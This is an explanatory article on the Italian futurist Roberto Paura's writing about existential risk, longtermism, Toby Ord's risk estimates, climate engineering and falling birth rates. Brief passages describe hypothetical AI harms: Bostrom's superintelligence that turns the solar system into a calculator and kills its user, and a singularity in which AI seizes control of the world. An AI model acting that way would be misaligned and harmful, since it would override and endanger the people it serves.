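# Roberto Paura's Italian-language writing on existential and global catastrophic risk

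## Who is Roberto Paura, and what has Paura written about existential risk?

Roberto Paura, born in 1986, is an Italian science journalist and futurist who has been president of the Italian Institute for the Future in Naples since 2013. Alongside books and articles on physics, science fiction and forecasting, Paura has written about existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. The researchers who established this field wrote in English, many of them at Oxford and Cambridge. Paura presents their ideas to Italian readers and argues with them, mostly in book reviews, where readers can easily mistake the reviewed author's opinions for Paura's own.

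### Journalist and futurist

Paura came to the subject through science journalism. In iGuzzini's *All possible futures* (2023), an English-language interview on the website of an Italian lighting company, Paura recalls meeting experts from many fields as a journalist and noticing how urgent the topic of the future was and how few people studied it. Paura had studied international relations and nuclear physics, but denies being a political scientist or a physicist, and was then finishing another degree, in history. According to an undated biographical note from SZN, the marine zoology institute in Naples, Paura has also worked at the city's science museum, Città della Scienza, edited a popular-science book series called "Megaverso", and done doctoral research at the University of Perugia with funding from Italy's national institute for nuclear physics. The bibliography at Author Wars' *Roberto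 Paura* includes essays on Isaac Asimov, *Dune* and the multiverse, and one on the future of AI.

iGuzzini credits Paura with founding the institute, its journal *Futuri* and an association of Italian futurists. Edgeryders' *Italian Institute for the Future*, a short profile on a community website, calls the institute the first Italian centre for futures studies, the systematic study of possible, probable and desirable futures. Paura draws a line between this and the older futurology, which in Paura's words "naively believes there is a foreseeable future out there". Futures studies has tools for estimating what is likely, such as statistical series and the Delphi survey, in which selected experts judge the probability and impact of future events. It also has tools for widening the view: scanning sources for early signs of change, and building several scenarios, including a preferable one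 from which to work back to decisions in the present. The institute teaches these methods to citizens, young people, businesses and public bodies, and it runs research observatories, debates and seminars.

Little of that work concerns the end of humanity. The news on the Italian Institute for the Future's *Center for European Futures* page includes a guide to twenty global "megatrends", a research series on the European Union, a handbook on digital skills for young people and an issue of *Futuri* on the future of organisations. The institute also belongs to ASviS, the Italian alliance for sustainable development. Paura's *Una road-map per il 2030*, in *Futuri* 9, introduces a discussion of Italians' quality of life in 2030, including climate adaptation and demographic change. Paura's writing on existential risk appears instead in long reviews for *Quaderni d'Altri Tempi*, an online magazine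 of cultural criticism.

### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave "existential risk" the definition that later writers built on. Bostrom sorts risks by scope, which may be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which may be "endurable" or "terminal". People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it, while a terminal one kills them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Such a disaster would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

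One of Bostrom's examples is a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked.

Global catastrophic risk is the wider category, covering very great harm on a world scale whether or not humanity could recover. It includes a world war with conventional weapons, which Bostrom says would be horrible but classifies as a "global endurable" risk because humanity could eventually rebuild. Permanence, rather than the number of deaths, makes a catastrophe existential, so one could in principle leave most people alive.

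Two features of the definition tend to drop out when others retell it. The first concerns probability, which Bostrom treats as a matter of the best current estimate. Before the first atomic test in 1945 there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physics has since shown this to be impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, since people at the time could not be sure. The other is how much the word "potential" covers. Bostrom names four kinds of existential disaster:

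- "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, by accident or on purpose.
- In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity", a society of technologically much enhanced beings.
- In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives in a form that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value.

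Only a bang is something nearly everyone would consider a disaster. A crunch is a disaster only to those who already think humanity ought to become something more than human, so a reader who rejects that ambition can accept the worry about extinction without accepting the rest.

Bostrom also argues that humanity must act before an extinction risk materializes, because societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and wars by suffering them repeatedly, and nobody can learn from an extinction. This prevention has a cost and must be international, since a safer world benefits everyone and markets tend to undersupply such goods.

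*Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo* (2023) explains "rischi esistenziali" more loosely than Bostrom does, as risks that could lead to the collapse of technological civilisation or even to human extinction. This wording includes a collapse from which people recovered after a few centuries, which would fail Bostrom's test. It excludes a stable world with advanced technology and no prospect of anything better, though such a world could meet Bostrom's test. The difference affects any ranking of dangers. Climate change could far more plausibly wreck an industrial civilisation than cause human extinction, so the case for calling it an existential risk is stronger under Paura's definition.

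Paura has also given two accounts of where the concept of existential risk came from. In *Interpretare il futuro?* (2019), Paura named a 2003 book by the British astronomer Martin Rees, published in Italy as *Il secolo finale*, as among the first to introduce it. The 2023 essay calls Bostrom the theorist of existential risk and cites his 2002 paper, which is the better attribution because the paper appeared a year before Rees's book.

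### The Oxford and Cambridge centres

Two university centres gave researchers a place to study existential risk. One was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005 to bring philosophers, mathematicians and scientists together on large questions about humanity's prospects, including extinction. The institute closed in April 2024. A year earlier, Paura had described it as a product of the Oxford Martin School, the university's school for research on global problems, and named Bostrom as its director and the philosopher Toby Ord as a member.

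According to CSER's *About us*, Rees set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Huw Price, then Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. They wanted to direct a small part of the university's intellectual resources to securing a long-term future for humanity. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, and the centre studies biological and environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The centre aims to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", which is much closer to Paura's gloss than to Bostrom's definition.

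Paura mentions only Rees as the founder of the Cambridge centre. This slip happens to help Paura's argument, which contrasts Rees, a scientist who has long warned about unregulated technology, with the entrepreneur Elon Musk and his naive faith in progress. The contrast is less clear because Tallinn, also a technology entrepreneur, helped to start the centre.

### The writings, 2019 to 2025

Paura's review *Interpretare il futuro?* (10 September 2019) covers three books that the publisher Treccani had just brought out in Italian in a new series. Rees's *On the Future* and Peter Frase's *Four Futures* were translated from English. The third book, by the historians Christophe Bonneuil and Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, was translated from French. Paura reports Rees's warnings about climate change, nuclear war, biotechnology and AI, and his view that technology alone will not save anyone. Bonneuil and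 Fressoz claim that people understood the damage of industry long before anyone spoke of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological age of human impact. In 1832, for example, Charles Babbage, the English pioneer of computing, remarked on the quantities of harmful gas that steam engines put into the air. Frase combines abundance or scarcity with equality or hierarchy to get four possible societies. The worst is "exterminism", in which the rich retreat to safety and leave everyone else to die out.

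Paura uses the phrase "existential risk" twice in this review, first to introduce Rees and again in the last sentence. There Paura concludes from all three books that "turbo-capitalism" is the real culprit behind the destruction of the ecosphere, growing inequality, the weakening of global ethics and the existential risks of technology. According to Paura, Rees blames scientists who lack an ethical code and a society that cannot look far ahead. The charge against capitalism comes from the other two books and from Paura.

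Three years later, in 2022, the Turin publisher Codice released Paura's book *Occupare il futuro*. According to a bookseller's description, Paura starts from the old dream of a science that could know future events as historians know past ones, like the "psychohistory" of Asimov's novels. This dream has influenced economists, political scientists, strategists and cyberneticians, but it runs up against the limits of prediction, the complexity of social systems and the idea that the future is not fixed. Paura then tells the history of forecasting and of futurologists' scenarios about global risks, and proposes that people use the same tools to imagine different futures. The description calls the result a manifesto. It mentions "rischi globali" (global risks) but not existential ones, though a blurb is poor evidence of how much space the book gives to extinction.

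Paura's essay of 18 April 2023 on Musk and longtermism deals most directly with the field. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future is a leading moral priority because future people count as much as present ones. The essay reviews an Italian book, Fabio Chiusi's *L'uomo che vuole risolvere il futuro*, which is an ideological critique of Musk. Paura agrees with Chiusi that Musk is a technological solutionist, someone who treats political and social problems as engineering problems with a technical answer. Going beyond the book, Paura also worries that disgust with Musk will discredit all concern for the long term.

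This is also where Paura does the most to bring English-language work to Italian readers. The reading list includes the English editions of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Ord's *The Precipice*, along with two of Bostrom's papers. Italians who don't read English would depend on Paura's account of these texts. Paura reports Ord's odds for three individual dangers but omits Ord's overall estimate, which the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives as a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Rees's books and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* are listed in Italian translation, so readers could check Paura's account of those themselves.

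The interview with iGuzzini followed in May 2023, while Italians were arguing over a temporary block on ChatGPT. Asked whether futures studies places any hope in technology, Paura divides the profession into techno-optimists, who expect technology to solve all of humanity's problems in the long run, and techno-realists, and sides with the realists. Paura objects to the power of a few large companies, which have made their visions of the future dominant, but adds that this does not imply hostility to machines. Paura does not bring up superintelligence.

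Several of Paura's other essays in *Quaderni d'Altri Tempi* are mainly about AI. *Come è difficile sognare topolini elettrici* goes back to cybernetics and information theory at the end of the Second World War and follows the long effort to write programs that could pass the Turing test. *In cerca del fantasma dentro la macchina* starts from a 1960 book on magic and science to suggest a counter-history of AI, in which inventors begin by imitating nature much as magicians do.

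The most recent, *La grande (dis)illusione tra IA e next big thing*, dated 6 June 2025, reviews three books: an Italian collection of critical essays on AI, an Italian popular account of quantum computing, and the Italian edition of *Co-Intelligence* by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor in the United States. Paura describes the rise of language models and the disappointment that followed. In Paura's account, the models of that time were unreliable, predictable and rather dull, and they used creative work without payment. Mollick's cheerfulness about productivity irritates Paura, who asks whether productivity was what people had wanted from AI. The review does not discuss existential risk, but Paura does cite the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in the 1960s that an intelligent machine would be humanity's last invention, since machines would make all the later ones. Writers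 on superintelligence usually quote Good's line as a warning, whereas Paura uses it to open a passage about boredom.

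## Which risks does Paura treat as the gravest, and where does AI stand among them?

In essays on longtermism, AI, the Anthropocene and climate fiction, Paura never personally ranks the risks. The 2023 essay on Musk gives Toby Ord's odds for three dangers but doesn't say whether they are right. Paura's choice of arguments suggests that ecological breakdown comes first, since the essays return to it repeatedly and treat it as already under way. Paura also defends the worry about falling birth rates, even though Musk shares it. Paura thinks superintelligence deserves some attention but has much more to say about the AI that companies already sell.

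### Ord's odds

Paura uses Ord's estimates to help answer a charge against longtermism. He reads MacAskill as always giving a danger that could kill everyone priority over one that could kill 99% of people. According to the charge, longtermists must therefore put asteroids above climate change, although climate change is far more probable. Paura replies that the matter is less clear-cut. MacAskill writes at length about the benefits of decarbonisation, and Ord puts the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century at 1 in 150 million and the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000. Ord's figure for unaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals do not match human values, is 1 in 10.

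A 1 in 1,000 climate risk is 150,000 times as great as a 1 in 150 million asteroid risk. A longtermist who thinks all existential catastrophes are about equally bad would therefore rank climate change well above asteroids. The charge only works if climate change has no chance at all of ending humanity's prospects.

However, the comparison mixes two different quantities. In *The Precipice*, 1 in 150 million is the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Ord estimates the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million, which is higher because it also covers comets and the far more numerous smaller asteroids. Paura's phrase "extinction-level impact" is a fair description of the first number, but the climate estimate should be compared with the second. This reduces the ratio from 150,000 to 1,000, which still supports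 Paura's point.

| Danger | Odds in Paura's essay | Ord's estimate of existential risk over 100 years | How many times greater Ord's AI risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 150 million (large asteroids only) | about 1 in 1 million | 100,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 | – |

The same numbers also limit Paura's defence. Anyone who accepts them will worry about AI a hundred times as much as about climate change, so a critic can repeat the complaint with AI in place of the asteroid. Engineered pandemics, which Paura leaves out, would make nearly as strong an example, because Ord puts their risk at 1 in 30. The climate figure also covers only the chance that warming destroys humanity's long-term potential. It leaves out the famines and floods that humanity would survive, which are what most people who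 worry about the climate fear.

All the existential estimates are Ord's judgements. Astronomers can count large asteroids and calculate their orbits, but there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, the odds would be 1 in 30 and about 1 in 333, and AI would still be about eleven times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from nuclear war had risen since the book came out and that the climate risk had fallen, which would widen the gap between climate change and AI.

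### Superintelligence, "perhaps never"

After reporting Ord's figure for AI, Paura names Musk as one of the main supporters of the belief behind it, then turns to discussing Musk. Paura's own opinion comes near the end, in a single sentence. Paura writes that superintelligence is not imminent and may never exist, but asks whether it is necessarily wrong to consider the risks of future AI, provided that present problems aren't neglected, and plainly expects the answer "no".

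Paura's view is milder than Ord's but doesn't contradict it. Someone who gave superintelligence an even chance of arriving this century, and a 1 in 5 chance of ending in catastrophe if it did, would reach Ord's 1 in 10 while agreeing with Paura that it may never come. To disagree with Ord, Paura would have to say how unlikely superintelligence is, and his essay includes no figure.

Paura offers an argument from precedent. People dismissed Bill Gates and others as alarmists when they tried to prevent a viral pandemic, as they had dismissed the Club of Rome, which warned in the early 1970s about what endless economic growth would do to the biosphere. Ord drew a gloomier lesson from Covid-19, telling Aluffi (2020) in an interview for *La Repubblica* that the pandemic had not made people wiser, because they still could not think about future generations. Paura's examples are good reasons to hear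 a warning out, but they can't show which warnings are right. He picked cases where the alarm looks justified in hindsight, and many confident prophecies of disaster have failed.

The condition about present problems matters more to Paura than the probability. Musk helped to start OpenAI and gave tens of millions of dollars to centres working on superintelligence, including the Future of Life Institute. Paura asks what is wrong with that and says Fabio Chiusi explains it well. Chiusi writes that Musk calls for rules on AI but took no part in the debate on the European Union's AI law and ignored campaigns against algorithmic discrimination and biometric surveillance, preferring vague statements of principle. This is a fair complaint about Musk, but it does not show that research on future AI in general takes attention away from present abuses. A government can ban biometric surveillance and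 also test new models for dangerous abilities.

Paura's older essay *Benvenuti nel reale Antropocene* describes the "technological singularity", the moment when a self-aware AI, superior to humans, takes control of the world and "normal" humans are headed for extinction. Paura presents this as a belief that goes with Silicon Valley's hopes of conquering death, and does not assess how likely it is. Paura is troubled by the inequality in this scenario, in which a small elite would enhance itself and dominate everyone else.

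### The disappointment of 2025

By June 2025, Paura had grown more dismissive of existing AI. Two years earlier, Microsoft researchers had reported "sparks" of general intelligence, the ability to do any intellectual task that a human can, in OpenAI's model GPT-4. Paura writes that the feverish expectations that followed did not last, and agrees with the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli that AI is a statistical tool for finding patterns beyond human reach and is not intelligent. Paura describes generative models as faster, statistical versions of ourselves that therefore reproduce our mistakes, and adds that until recently one could still get them to output that a kilo of iron weighs more than a kilo of hay.

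Pasquinelli also argues that such systems can neither recognise nor produce anything new. Paura concludes from this that they have no real power to predict, at a time when spotting early signs of change can be a matter of life and death. Other futurists disagree. The slides for Osservatorio AI4Innovation's *AI e declino demografico* (2026), a March webinar with Paura on the panel, promote AI as a way to catch those signs. According to the slides, it can pick up trends in patents, scientific papers and online conversations before they reach the usual reports. The slides include no test of this claim, and they don't show what Paura himself thinks.

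The danger in the 2025 essay is an "imperialism of machines", in which large companies turn the old promise of abundance into inequality. The essay neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier judgement that superintelligence may never come. Paura ends by claiming that the same will to replace human beings lies behind AI, quantum computing and the space business, and calls it the only real, though unconscious, aim of the contemporary economy. Ord's unaligned AI has goals that conflict with human values, whereas Paura's machines need no goals of their own because the economy supplies the motive. Paura promises to return to the idea but gives no evidence for it here. Companies certainly replace workers to save money, but that does not show that the whole economy has a single hidden purpose.

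Parts of the essay are already out of date. By late 2026, models have improved so much that the riddle about iron and hay is no guide to their abilities, and the claim that they produce nothing new no longer holds. This progress also makes "not around the corner" a much less safe assumption than it was in April 2023. "Perhaps never" is a weak reason for delay when the people building these systems expect to succeed, though it hasn't been refuted.

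On 3 September 2026, Paura was the guest on Radio Radicale's *Oggi Futuro*, in an episode about learning to live in "deep time" and escaping the trap of the present. The episode's keywords include AI, democracy, ethics and institutions. For the programme's 30 September episode on AI and global risks, Radio Radicale invited Gloria Puppi, from the advisory board of Paura's institute. Paura's bluntest complaint about the industry, that the future risks "colonisation" by Big Tech, appears in the headline of an undated interview listed by SISSA's *Roberto Paura a Trieste*.

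### Climate change and the temptation to engineer it

Paura writes about ecological damage without the "perhaps" used for superintelligence. In the Anthropocene essay, Paura complains that people have known about the danger since at least the 1970s but have taken no concrete action despite growing alarm. Paura also doubts that faster technological progress alone will solve the problem. The left-wing "accelerationists" Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams want to speed up automation until capitalism collapses and a fairer society without work replaces it. Paura reports that the philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, in reply, fear ecological collapse would come first.

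Paura also rejects the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement's proposal that people save the Earth by no longer having children. Paura argues that humans have a decisive role in the biosphere, so their disappearance would endanger many other species, but gives no examples. The claim is true of farm animals and some species that depend on conservation, but for many wild species the opposite seems more likely. The argument against human extinction would be stronger if it rested on the value of human lives.

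Paura wants a civilisation that stops exploiting the Earth but goes on developing. Paura argues that any philosophy of closed, circular systems that denies human development will fail, because a civilisation that stops developing stagnates and then dies. This brings Paura closer to Bostrom's worry about a "crunch" than the 2023 definition of existential risk suggests. But Bostrom hopes for posthumanity, while Paura wants humanity to become an "ecological species" before it becomes a multiplanetary one. In Paura's account, Musk reverses this order by caring more about Mars as a spare planet than about governments' efforts to go green on Earth.

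In the same essay, Paura is hostile to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate by technical means. Paura calls it the prime example of Silicon Valley's technological solutionism, because it aims to adapt the biosphere to unlimited growth. Paura also holds that accepting the technological enhancement of the human body means accepting the technological transformation of the Earth. The bibliography at Author Wars lists a 2018 essay by Paura on this pairing of "biohacking" and "ecohacking". Paura's inference is too quick. A person can approve of gene therapy or a brain implant and still think it reckless to dim the sun, because the rest of the world can't consent the way a patient can.

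By May 2024 Paura had come to discuss geoengineering as a choice that societies may really face. His *Le future guerre del clima secondo Neal Stephenson* reviews the Italian edition of *Termination Shock*, a novel by the American science-fiction writer Neal Stephenson. In the novel, the billionaire T.R. Schmidt owns a great deal of property in Houston, which the heat has made unliveable. On his land in Texas he builds an enormous gun that fires sulphur into the stratosphere, where it cools the planet as a large volcanic eruption does. The Netherlands and Venice, which fear the rising sea, more or less support him. In India, people fear the scheme will block the monsoon and cause famine, and a young social-media star from Punjab sets out to save his country from it.

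Paura sees two dangers in this plot. Oil companies and polluting states could adopt geoengineering so that they can go on polluting, and one very rich libertarian could start it without asking anybody, although the effects would be global and unpredictable. Stephenson takes no side. Paura does not endorse geoengineering either, but he calls for a public and democratic debate to begin now, before some billionaire decides alone. The novel's title refers to a further hazard, which the review does not discuss. If someone sprayed for decades and then suddenly stopped, the warming that the spraying had masked would arrive within a few years. A war or an economic collapse could interrupt the spraying and so bring on a second catastrophe. Climate change might come to threaten civilisation as a whole through links of this kind.

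Part of Paura's case for taking the scenario seriously is that Stephenson's novels anticipated the metaverse, cryptocurrency and, according to *The Atlantic*, generative AI. This is poor evidence of foresight because it counts only the successes. The better reason is the plot itself, in which a single actor can afford to change the climate and no authority can stop him.

### Fewer people, but richer ones

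Musk has called demographic decline by far the main danger to human civilisation. Chiusi attributes this view to longtermism combined with a wish for more births, and warns that it could easily lead to opposing abortion. Paura quotes the warning but says the worry about falling births has a sound basis, because human civilisation is not prepared for a shrinking population and the decline is much closer than most people think.

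Italy is an example of what Paura has in mind. According to slides from Osservatorio AI4Innovation, the country of 58.9 million had 370,000 births in 2024, or 1.18 children per woman. The median age is 49.1, the highest in the European Union, and there are fewer than three people of working age for each person over 65. This demographic decline means serious trouble for pensions, care and the supply of skilled workers, but it isn't an existential risk. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so at Italy's rate each generation is a little over half the size of the last. If the whole world had Italy's birth rate and never recovered, humanity would still take about twelve generations, well over three centuries, to fall below ten million. That would leave people a great deal of time to change course, which an asteroid or an unaligned AI might not.

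Paura argues that a smaller population, which most people welcome as good news for the planet, could still speed up environmental destruction. As incomes rise, birth rates fall but ecological footprints grow, so the world could end up with fewer people consuming more in total.

Total damage to the planet can rise while the population falls, because it equals the number of people multiplied by the average damage each one does. If the population falls by 20%, a 25% rise in damage per person leaves the total unchanged (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and any larger rise increases it. Even with small annual changes, the total can grow. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year while incomes grow by 2% and cleaner technology cuts the damage per unit of income by 1%, damage per person grows by about 1% a year and total damage rises.

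This does not make falling birth rates the cause of the damage. In Paura's own account, income drives both trends, and at any given income fewer people do less harm than more people would. A low birth rate would make things worse only if having fewer children made people so much richer, or so much more wasteful, that their extra consumption exceeded what the missing people would have consumed, and the essay gives no evidence of this. The link between income and damage can also weaken. Britain's carbon emissions have fallen a long way since 1990 while average income has risen, though other kinds of ecological damage may not have fallen.

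The argument still usefully warns against complacency, because a shrinking population will not protect the biosphere unless consumption also changes. AI could make this warning more urgent. Osservatorio AI4Innovation presents AI as a way for Italy to make up for its shortage of workers by getting "more capacity per person" from a smaller population. If that works, output per person will rise, and the effect on the biosphere will depend on what people do with the extra wealth.

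## Does Paura accept longtermism?

Paura shares the longtermists' concern for future generations but rejects the order of priorities he thinks they derive from it. In his 2023 essay on Musk, he calls longtermism an ideology but ends by defending long-term thinking against longtermism's critics. He never says how much a future life should count relative to a present one, so readers have to infer his position from what he concedes to each side.

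### The trouble with Musk

Paura fears that Musk's ideas are infecting all discussion of the future, until nobody else can think about it. He recalls that in 2015 Musk was a pleasant change from executives getting rich on smartphones and social networks. Musk talked about Mars colonies and clean cars, and people raised on science fiction warmed to him. Then he spread conspiracy theories against lockdowns during the pandemic, and later he bought Twitter. Paura concludes that Musk cares less about the future than about imposing his own version of it.

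Paura accepts Chiusi's charge that Musk is a technological solutionist, and links the impatience with politics that goes with solutionism to Ayn Rand, the philosopher of radical free markets who is admired in Silicon Valley. Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg fit the description too, but in Paura's reading of Chiusi, longtermism sets Musk apart from them.

Paura explains that longtermists want any political programme to put existential risks first because they give future people equal weight. He traces this to effective altruism, which Chiusi sums up as applying reason and science to philanthropy to do the most good per unit of money. Paura concludes that a longtermist would rather fund colonies on Mars, where billions more people could be born, than the fight against climate change.

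In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill asks for less than this. He argues that future people matter a great deal, but denies that their interests must always weigh the same as those of the living. He thinks people may give extra weight to family, friends and fellow citizens, and to those whose work has benefited them. Longtermism also doesn't by itself imply that we should colonize Mars. A colony would help humanity survive disasters confined to the Earth, such as an asteroid impact, but it might not protect against unaligned AI, which Ord considers far more likely to ruin humanity's future.

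### Killing 99% and killing everyone

Paura is most troubled by the rule he finds in MacAskill, that a danger to 100% of humanity always comes before a danger to 99%. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) made the comparison long before MacAskill's book. In *Reasons and Persons*, he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

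Utilitarians would agree with Parfit because extinction destroys so much possible happiness. He also expected support from people who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and moral progress. For them, extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements probably lie ahead.

MacAskill offers a convenient figure for the future at stake. If humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and the population stays at its present size, 80 trillion people are still to be born. Starting from a world of eight billion, and ignoring births lost while the survivors rebuild, the two catastrophes compare like this:

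| | 99% die and humanity recovers | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| People killed | 7.92 billion | 8 billion |
| Survivors | 80 million | 0 |
| Future people lost | 0 | 80 trillion |
| Total lives lost | 7.92 billion | about 80.008 trillion |

Counting only the people killed, extinction is about 1% worse. Counting future people equally, it is about 10,100 times worse.

Even so, "always" does not follow. Parfit asks how bad each war would be if it happened, but anyone choosing which danger to work on must also ask how likely each one is. Suppose the 99% catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and extinction has a 1 in 10 million chance. The expected loss is then about 79 million lives from the lesser catastrophe and 8 million from extinction, so a longtermist who could prevent either at the same cost should start with the lesser one. On these figures, the 99% catastrophe takes priority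 whenever it is more than about 10,100 times as likely as extinction.

That threshold also assumes the survivors are certain to recover. If they had a 1% chance of never recovering, the 99% catastrophe would carry an expected loss of another 800 billion future lives, and would need to be only about 100 times as likely as extinction to deserve priority. History is little help in estimating the chance of recovery, since even the Black Death killed only around a tenth of the world's people, according to *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a Happier World video based on MacAskill's chapter about collapse. The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, whose work Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present* discusses, want the field to spend less time looking for the single hazard that kills everyone and more on the processes that raise the overall chance of extinction.

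MacAskill agrees with Parfit that extinction would be much worse than a disaster that killed 99.9% of people. But he weighs dangers by probability as well as by size, so the word "always" misstates his position. The complaint about climate change is stronger. In a passage quoted by Schliesser (2022) in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, MacAskill considers warming of seven to ten degrees. He calls the harm to poor tropical countries a "colossal injustice", but finds it hard to see how even this much warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Someone who worries about climate change because of that injustice will still find his priorities strange.

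The rule also comes closer to being true as the imagined future grows. MacAskill considers a humanity that survives for hundreds of millions of years, with a million future people for each person alive today. If humanity were certain to recover from the lesser catastrophe, preventing it would then take priority only if it were about a million times as likely as extinction. For a future spread across the galaxies, almost no difference in probability would be large enough to give it priority.

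### Bostrom's unborn trillions

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a future on that scale. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might build computers around each star that together carry out 10⁴² operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated lives every century. Each second of delay in settling it therefore loses about 10²⁹ possible lives. Even if computers can't host minds, and each star instead supports ten billion biological humans, the loss is more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

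Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, even though this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

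Paura cites the paper while discussing falling birth rates. He writes that for Bostrom the question is how many billions of billions of people might not be alive in a billion years if we don't have children today. This is a poor summary, since the paper is about extinction and delays in settling space and does not discuss birth rates. By its reasoning, if a shortage of births delayed space settlement by a century, that would matter very little compared with a small change in the risk of extinction. Fewer births would be a grave loss only if they made settlement less likely to ever happen.

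Bostrom also limits the conclusion to "standard utilitarians", who want to maximise total well-being. Others hold that our duties are mainly to people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. For them, he says, extinction would be bad because it would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then living. He puts this in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. If some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, speed would matter on this view as well as safety.

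It is harder to decide whether an unlived life is a loss at all than to do the arithmetic. Parfit saw that adding up well-being leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than many billions of people living very well. He looked for a theory that would avoid this conclusion and solve related puzzles, but admitted that he had failed to find one.

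### What the critics fear

Chiusi objects to treating each human being as a mere reservoir of value for humanity as a whole. This fairly describes how *Astronomical Waste* counts people. His warning that such thinking leads easily to opposing abortion is less convincing. If value is simply added up, an embryo has no special claim, because a child conceived later would add just as much. Bostrom mentions fetuses and fertilised eggs only when discussing the rival view, as an exception to its general lack of concern for people who do not yet exist.

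Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had published a book defending the general idea, calls longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in *Against longtermism*, an essay for *Aeon* in October 2021. Paura quotes the insult but leaves out Torres's argument that people who put humanity's potential above everything else may become more willing to let actual people suffer for it. Torres begins a companion essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Cambridge centre, that climate change won't be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". That estimate is defensible under Bostrom's definition, but Torres worries about what a rich donor will do with it.

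Some longtermist writing supports this worry. Umbau quotes a 2013 dissertation by the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead, who concluded that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country. He reasoned that richer countries are more innovative and productive, so a life saved there has larger effects on later generations. In practice, cost is a reason to help poor countries instead, since the same money saves far more lives there. But the argument still makes a person's worth depend on their usefulness to the future, which is what Torres fears.

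Defenders of longtermism complain, with some justice, that Torres quotes selectively. For example, Torres repeats Bostrom's line that priorities "number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk, but omits the words limiting it to standard utilitarians. Andrea Daniele Signorelli's article in *Il Tascabile* (March 2023) presents longtermism as Silicon Valley's new fanatical utopia. Paura quotes its phrase "millenarian sect", meaning a group that awaits a great final transformation. The phrase fits those who expect AI to bring either paradise or extinction within a few years, but it fits MacAskill poorly, because he says his book is meant to prompt research and does not offer final answers about what to do.

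### Presentism and the reply to the critics

Paura thinks these attacks could discredit worthwhile long-term thinking too. Isaac Asimov and Iain Banks, two of Musk's favourite novelists, imagined very distant futures, and both were left-wing progressives who would be horrified by Musk's outbursts. No one would call the Oxford Martin Commission extremist for asking institutions to look further ahead. Paura argues that if every mention of the long term sounds like Musk, other people will stop talking about it. Rich technologists will then be free to design futures that suit white, wealthy Western men, while everyone else remains stuck in an "extended present" with no workable alternative.

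Paura uses "presentism" to mean a society's inability to think or plan beyond the present. He says it was until recently considered the great evil of the modern age, and that some critics of longtermism now treat it almost as a virtue. He does not name these critics, and several critics of longtermism do not hold that view. In The Conversation's *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism*, the philosopher Rupert Read sides with Torres but also calls for "true long-term thinking", which would include concern for the world a thousand years from now, when most of its ice may have melted. Umbau's essay explicitly exempts long-term thinking itself from criticism. But it also reports an argument Vaden Masrani takes from the philosopher Karl Popper, that the present is the only time we can reliably affect and only people suffering now can be helped now. This is much closer to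 the attitude Paura has in mind.

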